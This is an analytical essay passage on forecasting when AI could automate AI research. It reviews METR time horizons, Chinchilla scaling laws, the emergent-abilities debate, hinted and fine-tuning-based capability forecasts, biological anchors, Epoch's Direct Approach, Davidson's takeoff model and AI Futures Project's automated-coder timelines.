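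A time horizon measured on well-defined tasks does not carry over to research in general. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, where feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information themselves. Their performance also fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

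The November update included work closer to choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same month, Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google on real research work imply far shorter horizons than METR's chart. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. Internal tasks differ from METR's in content as well as messiness, so the comparison can't show how much of the shortfall comes from poor judgement, missing context or unreliability.

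## Predicting abilities from smaller models

METR's charts extrapolate over time, whereas premise 5 requires extrapolation over scale. A developer would train a series of small models with one method and use them to predict the much larger scale at which a model will start to improve itself. This kind of prediction works well for a model's loss, the error that pre-training reduces, but less reliably for abilities, and most of the evidence comes from tests with short questions rather than research tasks.

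### The Chinchilla loss law

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to it, so a lower loss means better predictions. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the average loss with the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

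$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having only $D$ training tokens. Their constants gave

$$L = 1.6934 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.3392}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.2849}}$$

Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's team trained using their results.

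The constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again:

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop too early. This also produced error margins so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original constants imply that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla.

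The two versions nearly agree within the range of the original experiments and drift apart outside it. With 20 tokens per parameter, they give:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | $5.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| 70 billion | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | $5.9 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.81 | 1.89 |

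Researchers still disagree about the details. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds that the constants change if one fits the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. In one test of distant extrapolation, the Chinchilla formula's error was six times as large as the new formula's, but in another the errors were almost equal.

Developers who tune small models badly can also get the law wrong or miss it altogether. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not find a usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Smaller models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the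 settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

A developer could forecast the loss perfectly and still not know when an ability will appear, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a thousand is a step in reasoning about an experiment, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. The model's probability of getting such a step right rises from 5% to 37%, a large improvement for a research agent, but this lowers the average loss by only 0.002, which is too little to notice on a chart.

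### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. The usual examples, listed in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), include multi-step reasoning and specialised coding.

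In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring: "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025)). If a 30-token answer gets credit only when every token is right, raising accuracy per token from 90% to 99% raises the share of correct answers from 4% to 74%. The same compounding makes small gains in reliability look like sudden gains on long tasks. When Schaeffer and colleagues used smoother measures, most of the jumps disappeared. They allowed that some jumps might be real, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which reports abrupt changes in a small model under several continuous measures.

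Du, Zeng and colleagues made the main reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them throughout training on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. On these four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which the scores began to rise.

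When Du and colleagues plotted models' scores against loss, models of different sizes followed the same curve. A small model that trains for long enough can therefore acquire an ability before a larger one that has trained less. This is evidence for a threshold in loss rather than in parameter count.

To answer Schaeffer's objection, Du and colleagues also scored the two exams with smooth measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct choice was still flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, which measures squared error in the probabilities, improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four choices a probability of 25%. The models had become less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right.

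Du and colleagues make a good case for real jumps on the exams, but a weaker one for mathematics, where they kept the all-or-nothing score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to the wrong choices. A model's probability for the right choice can double from 10% to 20%, but if its probability for one wrong choice rises from 5% to 25%, its answer changes from right to wrong.

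Some tasks have no smoother measure for forecasters to use. On an exam they can use the probability a model gives to the correct answer, but nobody can write down the correct text of a research project in advance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) add in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. Code for training a model is useless if 99% of it is right but the remaining 1% makes the run fail.

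### From a loss threshold to a model size

If an ability appears at a known loss, a scaling law can convert that loss into a model size. With a fixed amount of training data, Du and colleagues write the smallest size that has the ability as

$$N_{\min} = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

where $\eta$ is the loss at which the ability appears, $L_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and $N_0$ and $\alpha_N$ are fitted constants. As $\eta$ gets close to $L_\infty$, the bracket approaches zero and the required size grows without limit.

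When the loss is near its lower limit, a small error in the loss threshold causes a large error in the compute estimate. With the corrected Chinchilla constants and 20 tokens per parameter, an ability that appears at a loss of 2.00 would need about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. At a loss of 1.95 it would need $1.5 \times 10^{24}$, six times as much, and at 1.90 it would need $2.1 \times 10^{25}$, 14 times as much as at 1.95. A forecaster who misjudged the threshold by 0.1 could be wrong about the compute by a factor of 85.

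The threshold of 2.2 also doesn't apply to other developers' models. Loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 on one company's data reflects a different level of skill from 2.2 on another's. But a loss threshold does work within one family of models. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found on a much simpler task that models of several sizes, except the smallest, acquired an ability at about the same loss.

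### Predicting abilities that small models already have

OpenAI made the best-known forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, OpenAI also accurately predicted GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems.

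The coding forecast worked with the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem. OpenAI found that

$$-\mathrm{E}[\log(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $\alpha$ and $k$ are fitted constants, and E is an average over problems. In an invented example with one problem, suppose a model with a thousandth of the final compute solves it in 1% of attempts, and a model with a hundredth solves it in 5%. The left side falls from 4.6 to 3.0, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.65. After two more tenfold increases it is 1.27, which means a pass rate of 28%. On a test that allows one attempt per problem, the two small models would both have looked close to useless.

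The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and used only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. The forecasts were close for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest one. So the company predicted how much an existing ability would improve, which is easier than predicting when a new one will appear.

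OpenAI also reported a task on which extrapolating from smaller models would have wrongly predicted a decline. The task, Hindsight Neglect, came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, but GPT-4 reversed the downward trend.

Such irregular trends are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, larger models did worse, scores rose and fell, the results were too noisy to use, there was no trend, or performance jumped.

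They also found that small changes to an experiment could change the trend. Three of the ten tasks that also appeared in a second study showed clearly different trends there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in the other, which gave the models fewer answers to choose from. On a task called CoQA, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

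The 39% figure applies to only one simple kind of formula, so other methods might still predict the remaining tasks. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how a model's accuracy would develop. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. A low average can still include a large error on the one task where a jump in accuracy matters.

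Other methods use existing models instead of training a special series. Ruan and colleagues' *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) infers a few underlying abilities from correlations between public benchmark scores across many model families, and uses these abilities in place of model size. This saves a lot of compute, but the families differ in data and training method as well as in scale.

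Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how long such relationships last. They used about 7,000 model versions released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate the best score achievable on six benchmarks with a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted the estimates to earlier generations and checked them on later ones. On four benchmarks, the share of later models that stayed below the estimated limit was within 2% of what they expected. In mathematics, the limit kept rising as developers' methods improved. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, they estimated a limit of 54% on the hardest level of the MATH problems. A forecast based on the limit from a year or two earlier would have overestimated the compute needed for a given mathematics score.

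### Predicting abilities that small models lack

A self-improvement threshold is harder to predict, because the small models below it may all score zero. Snell and colleagues tried to get information out of such models by fine-tuning them. A model that scores at chance with a few examples in its prompt may do better after training on thousands. With more fine-tuning data, the ability appears in weaker models. The researchers measured this shift with different amounts of data, then extrapolated back to estimate when the ability would appear with only the examples in a prompt.

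They described performance as flat down to some loss $\varepsilon$ and then rising in a straight line, and found that the turning point moves with the number of fine-tuning examples $d$ roughly as

$$\varepsilon(d) = k(\log d)^a + c$$

where $k$, $a$ and $c$ are fitted constants. To test this, they fitted the formula to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of them at or close to chance, and compared the forecast with models of 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the true turning point.

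This gives only a short warning. The turning point could be predicted from models trained with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on a grammar test, and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. If training compute grows three- or fourfold a year, as it has historically, a fourfold difference in compute amounts to about a year's notice. The thousandfold range of OpenAI's coding forecast would amount to five or six years.

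Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. Meta's Llama 2 models almost never solved the difficult programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, and the 70-billion-parameter version had a success rate of 0.16%. The researchers predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 lower, which would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Their margin of 0.1 in loss is generous, since at this scale it could mean an error of a factor of two or more in model size.

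A newer method reaches much further. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make a test easier by giving the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution. They then fit one formula to scores at every model size and every level of help:

$$P(c,H) = \max\big(F,\; l + (u-l)\,\sigma(\beta_1 c + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

$P$ is accuracy, $c$ is the logarithm of training compute, $H$ is the amount of help, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The other letters are fitted constants, and $F$ is the score of a model below the threshold. Compute and help are added inside the bracket, so more help has the same effect as a larger model. Setting $H$ to zero gives the prediction for a large model without help.

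They tested this on Delphi, a series of open models trained with $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP. Without help, every model below $10^{22}$ FLOP got only 0.5% to 2% of GSM8K right, while the largest got 25.9%. The hinted law predicted the final score to within 3 percentage points from models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, even though the jump looks like an emergent ability. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores missed by 13 points.

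The result weakens Wei and colleagues' conclusion that emergent abilities can't be predicted from smaller models. The small Delphi models differed in ability, but nearly all of them failed the test, so it couldn't detect the differences. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted a score near 100% for a model that scored 12%. The forecast made with hints was off by 3 points.

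The most accurate Delphi forecasts needed special conditions. The hints came from a stronger model that was given the full solution and influenced the small model's choice of each token. Van Adrichem and colleagues also trained most of the Delphi models three times from different random starting points and averaged the results. With one run per size, the average error over several forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. All the tests also had known solutions, which new research problems would not have.

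### Agents and reinforcement learning

Agent tasks make both approaches more expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a cyberattack exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, measuring its pass rate as OpenAI did for HumanEval would cost several million dollars for a single task. Smaller models are cheaper to run, but they also succeed less often. Hints could reduce the cost. Van Adrichem and colleagues propose replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the agent finish the task from there, but they have not tested this.

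*PACE* (2026) instead argues that cheaper tests can predict agent scores, because agents and ordinary tests draw on the same abilities. Fixing a bug in a software project, for example, requires planning, writing code and checking it, and simpler benchmarks measure each of these. If this works, a developer could use the cheaper tests to predict how well an existing model will do as an agent. To forecast a larger model's agent scores, the developer would first have to predict its scores on the cheaper tests from its scale. Combining the abilities may also be a skill in itself. Snell and colleagues similarly warn that their fine-tuning method may work less well for agents because agents have to combine many skills.

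Researchers have begun to find scaling laws for reinforcement learning too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a training run of 100,000 GPU-hours whose early results accurately predicted its later ones, though this was extrapolation within a single run, not from a small model to a large one. The paper also reports that performance plateaus at different levels depending on the training method, and that a method that does better with little compute can do worse with a lot. A small trial could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong method for a large run.

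*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts performance for training runs with up to a hundred times more compute. Its systems learned to play two simple games, Starpilot and Craftax, and did not involve language. Elo ratings, which rank players by comparing their results, were much more predictable than average game scores. In Craftax, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, so even a good forecast of performance would not give a simple rule for choosing model size.

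### Extrapolating self-improvement

The best candidate for such a forecast is the relative generation-verification gap, which measures how much of the possible improvement a model gets by filtering its own answers. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Their GSM8K figures allow a rough test if we assume that compute grew in proportion to parameters. A line through the results for Qwen-1.5 0.5B and 14B predicts a relative gap of about 12% for the 72B model, which is fairly close to the measured 15% given the fivefold increase in size from 14B.

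However, the line doesn't hold for other models. Under the same assumption, the relative gap rises by about 6 points for each tenfold increase in compute in the Qwen-2 family and by about 12 in Llama-2. A developer who used the slope from another company's models could be wrong by a factor of two. On trivia questions, the gap stays near zero at every model size.

A positive gap also does not by itself mark the onset threshold, because imperfect training can cancel a small gain. To find the threshold, a developer would need to forecast the actual effect of a round of self-improvement, which can be negative. The experiment in which models edited their own weights shows how hard this forecast could be. The scoring gave credit for partial progress, as a forecaster would want, but the smaller models' scores did not indicate that the largest model would complete every step, or that one model's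 edit had ruined that model's answers.

Hints could provide a better test. A developer could give models of several sizes the first tenth of the researchers' notes from a finished project, then the first fifth, and so on, and record how often each model completes the work. This would turn a test that every small model fails into one with a measurable trend. It would need many finished projects that the models had not seen in training, a reliable way to grade the results, and a lot of money. The notes would also reveal which direction to take, and choosing a direction was what the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did worst.

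A more basic difficulty is that every scaling law assumes a fixed training method, whereas successful self-improvement changes it. In AI4AI-Bench, an agent replaced the training algorithm for a board puzzle, and no curve fitted to the old algorithm could have predicted the perfect score that followed. Better algorithms also lower the compute an ability requires from year to year, so a forecast that is correct for one method may be too late in dating when the first model crosses the threshold.

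Changes in memory can have the same effect, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. The Chinchilla law has terms for parameters and data but none for memory or the scaffold. Anyone forecasting an agent's abilities would have to hold memory and the scaffold fixed or include them in the forecast, as the hinted law includes help.

This approach works even less well for the self-sustaining threshold. Testing a series of small models could help estimate how much AI could speed up research. But such tests can't measure a laboratory's people and procedures, or discoveries nobody has made yet, and Burtsev's reproduction number depends on those too.

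OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before training its large models, and that it hoped other developers would do the same. The most useful prediction for premise 5 would be whether the next model, with a stated scaffold and budget, will improve or damage the training code it is given.

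## Forecasts of the compute and task length needed to automate AI research

Scaling laws can convert a target level of performance into a model size, but nobody has measured the level needed to automate AI research. Forecasters infer it from things they can measure, such as how much arithmetic the brain does, how closely a model's text resembles human writing, and how long a task an agent can finish. Their results give numerical estimates for premises 2 and 3, the requirements for scale and for long tasks. However, most of them estimate what it would take to automate either all valuable mental work or only the programming part of AI research, rather than AI research as a whole.

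### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), the most influential forecast of the early 2020s, estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. Cotra thought this could be either an automated scientist or AI that takes over a wide range of jobs.

Her main method starts from the brain. She assumes that a transformative model would do about $10^{16}$ operations per subjective second (the amount of experience a person has in one second), ten times her estimate for a human brain. From the ratio of arithmetic to parameters in existing networks, she infers a model with about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters. The training compute is then

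$$C = F \times H \times KP^{\alpha}$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per subjective second and $P$ the number of parameters. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples the model needs, which grows with its size. $H$ is the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, that takes about one token. When it runs a company, it might take years.

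With $K = 1700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the values Cotra uses in a worked example, the model needs about $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ training examples. If each lasts 32 seconds, training takes

$$10^{16} \times 32 \times (6.5 \times 10^{14}) \approx 2 \times 10^{32} \text{ FLOP}$$

If each lasts a year, or about 32 million seconds, it takes $2 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP, a million times as much, for a model of the same size. Cotra herself used a range of values for each quantity. Her median estimates were about $10^{31}$ FLOP for horizons of seconds to minutes, $3 \times 10^{34}$ for horizons of hours to days, and $10^{38}$ for horizons of up to decades.

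Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The case for a long horizon comes from evolution. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and still learned new skills far less efficiently than a person. Natural selection produced this efficiency in humans over generations lasting months or years, so she thought training might need similarly long episodes to distinguish a good learner from a slightly better one.

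But she also listed ways around this. People can reward a step that looks promising without waiting for the final result. A model can learn short reasoning steps and chain them together, or learn a rule on short problems that also works on long ones, as with arithmetic. Long-term skills might also need few examples. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned to win 20-minute games with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

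Small changes in such assumptions have large effects. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 4.4 years if that share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%.

### Did longer tasks need more data in proportion?

Judging by later models, the horizon in Cotra's formula seems to be much shorter than the tasks a model can complete. By her formula, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 800 billion training examples, and a larger model would need more. If each example had to last 12 hours, roughly the 50% time horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, the 70-billion-parameter model would need about a billion years of experience. At GPT-3's reading rate, that is $10^{17}$ tokens, about 7,000 times the 15 trillion that a model of this size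 might train on.

Similar evidence comes from Llama 3.1, whose three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) Meta trained on the same pre-training text. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that the larger models had longer time horizons, so a longer horizon didn't require more text. The paper measured these horizons less carefully than METR usually does. METR's horizon describes the tasks a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's describes the feedback a model needs in training.

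Whether a task is easy to check seems to matter more than its length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon on easily verified software tasks is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Developers can give a model plenty of quick, reliable feedback on such work, but not on its choice of research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. A long effective horizon could therefore still hold back the automation of research judgement, even though it did not hold back coding.

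### Why Cotra's dates were too late

Cotra's other anchors included the computation in a human childhood, at about $10^{28}$ FLOP, and in all of evolution, at $10^{41}$. She combined her anchors into a forecast centred on the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her date to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox, it reports that effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and a successor model had assumed 3.6-fold. Their assumptions about spending and chip prices were close to the actual figures. But Cotra assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, mainly on the evidence of one study of image classifiers, and the actual figure was about 200%.

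We can see how much this matters if we start from the roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and assume that effective compute grows at a constant rate.

| Compute needed (Cotra's medians) | Year reached at 3.6 times a year | Year reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{31}$ FLOP, short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
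| $10^{38}$ FLOP, long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |

The choice of horizon and the growth rate affect the dates in this table about equally, although Astral Codex Ten treats the horizon as less important. At the slower growth rate, going from the short to the long horizon adds about 13 years, while switching to the faster rate removes 7 to 12. Because growth is exponential, the dates vary much less than the compute estimates, and at the faster rate a ten-millionfold disagreement about compute becomes a seven-year disagreement about the date. The disagreement about compute still matters to a developer who wants to know whether the next training run will cross the threshold.

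### Telling a model from a person

Epoch AI's Direct Approach doesn't use the brain as a reference point. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) start from the idea that if a model's work is indistinguishable from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. They then ask how much text a judge would have to read to tell the two apart.

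The answer comes from the loss laws for pre-training. A model's excess loss, $L - E$, is its loss above the irreducible level $E$, and it measures how far the model's predictions are from the real distribution of human text. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both distributions exactly and begins with no opinion about who wrote a passage. Each token of human text moves the logarithm of the judge's odds towards the right answer by an average of $L - E$. The number of tokens the judge needs is therefore about

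$$n \approx \frac{s \ln(\text{odds})}{L - E}$$

with $s = 1$ for the ideal judge. If the excess loss is 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), odds of 10 to 1 take $2.30/0.01 = 230$ tokens, which is a long paragraph. A human judge notices less of the evidence, and the "slowdown factor" $s$ says how much less. With a slowdown of 50, the same judgement takes about 11,500 tokens, the length of a substantial scientific paper.

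To estimate the compute required, a forecaster chooses the length of text over which a model must pass as human, calculates the excess loss this allows, and uses a scaling law to find the compute needed to reach that loss. The estimate is very sensitive to the scaling law's constants. An excess loss of 0.01 takes about $3 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP with the constants that Hoffmann's team published for Chinchilla, which Barnett and Besiroglu used. The corrected constants that Besiroglu and others later published reduce this by a factor of 100, to about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP.

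The compute estimate is even more sensitive to the length of text and the slowdown. Under the corrected law, a model needs about 400,000 times the compute to go undetected for ten times as long. Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements of the slowdown, so they averaged the guesses of Epoch staff, and the middle 70% of the resulting range runs from about 10 to 290. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the compute estimate by a factor of more than 100 million. For the required length of text, the corresponding range was about 3,000 to 142,000 tokens. They proposed measuring the slowdown with an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it.

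Barnett and Besiroglu call their result a soft upper bound, because a model can be good at a job without passing for a person. A superhuman Go program, for example, plays moves that immediately show it isn't human. Copying an expert in every detail should be at least as hard as matching the expert's results, so a developer might need much less compute than the method implies.

The bound also depends on the scaling law staying accurate over many more orders of magnitude and on the developer having enough text. On the corrected constants, that is about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ tokens, more than 150 times 15 trillion. The text must show experts doing the work to be automated. A model that perfectly imitated the average web page wouldn't be a good AI researcher, and a finished paper leaves out most of the failed experiments and abandoned ideas that led to it. The chosen text length must cover the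 whole job, because a model could imitate an expert convincingly for the length of a paper and still fail at a six-month project.

Because of the human slowdown, the bound depends on how good the judges are. A model needs less compute to fool poor judges, so using them lowers the bound without making the model any more capable. This is a particular danger in research, where a wrong conclusion can read just as well as a right one.

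New data on loss may soon make this kind of forecast easier to check. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record in November 2026 of how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had improved, and proposed it as a way to track the pace of AI. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. The Direct Approach depends on the difference between a model's loss and the irreducible loss, so using these data would also require knowing the irreducible loss on the same text.

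### A range instead of a threshold

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extends Cotra's approach by modelling the period when AI can do some cognitive tasks but not all. Forecasts with a single compute requirement omit this period and treat AI as useless for research until it can do everything. The period begins with AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends with AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess is that AI at the end of the period requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI at the beginning.

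Davidson needs a range because partly capable AI speeds up its own development. Suppose AI does a share of the work in a research project instantly, and the researchers spend all their time on the rest. If AI does 20% of the work, the project goes 1.25 times as fast. At 50% it goes twice as fast, and at 90% ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, but the early part still brings the end closer. A model with one threshold would miss this and give a date that is too late. (Real projects would speed up less, because experiments take time and compute even if the researchers' own work takes none.)

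Effective compute would take about seven years to grow 10,000-fold at the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra and Davidson assumed, and about four years at 10.7-fold. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicted that going from 20% to 100% automation would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. His estimate is short because AI's contribution grows along the way. The median date for general AI in his model was 2043, and Crox's corrected growth figures moved it to 2030.

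The 10,000-fold range is a guess, and it covers the whole economy. AI research might be easier to automate than the average job because it is mostly code and text, in which case its range would end earlier. The framework, which the foundation Open Philanthropy published, also assumes that developers reach general AI by scaling up and refining current methods. It counts every improvement in software as an increase in effective compute, so it cannot represent the possibility that research needs a new kind of memory that no amount of compute can replace.

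Davidson's range suits self-improvement better than a single number does because there are two thresholds. AI's help begins to matter near the bottom of the range. The self-improvement loop may become self-sustaining later, depending on how fast research gets harder and how much AI can do.

### The time horizon of an automated coder

Recent forecasts start from tasks instead of brains or text. The AI Futures Project, founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as an AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. Its model first estimated the time horizon such an AI would have, and then the effective compute needed to reach that horizon.

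Kokotajlo initially guessed that an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% reliability. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

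The choice of requirement matters less than one might expect. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour in February 2026. If a working year has 2,000 hours and the doubling time stays constant, the dates are:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 4 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.4 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| 1 year | 11.0 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
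| 3 years | 12.6 | spring 2030 | mid-2033 |

Lowering the required horizon from three years to one moves the forecast date only about six months earlier at the faster rate. Kokotajlo's forecast of mid-2028 is more than a year earlier than the table's date for a one-year horizon, because his model assumes doublings get faster as AI helps with research and as horizons grow. The forecast therefore depends more on how much one expects the trend to accelerate than on the required horizon.

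Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) sets a lower requirement for automation to speed up AI research substantially. It suggests this might start once models can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Such a speedup could come well before a company would give up all its programmers.

By August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters had lost some confidence in the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecasters now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift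 of 20. Uplift minus one would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to rise from 1 to 19, reaching that level in about May 2028.

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, would delay the forecast date by only four months. The present uplift, assumed to be 2, is more of a problem because estimates of it vary widely. An earlier METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the date by about a year. The doubling time also comes partly from the staff surveys, but if staff exaggerate to the same degree each time, the doubling time would be distorted less than the uplift itself.

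A third method relates the leading AI company's revenue to its models' capabilities and relies on a guess of how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But the methods are not fully independent, because he chose the uncertain parameters for each one, and the group admits that it may have leaned towards values that confirmed its existing views.

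An automated coder would also not be a full automated researcher. The forecasters model research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, separately from coding. They mention preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did all their own engineering and still made poor research decisions, so a forecast date for the automated coder could be right even if full automation of research comes much later.

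### If compute growth slows

All these extrapolations assume that the resources behind the trend keep growing. Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to time horizons if they didn't. In their model, compute has two effects. It trains larger models, and it pays for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Algorithms, $A$, improve at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

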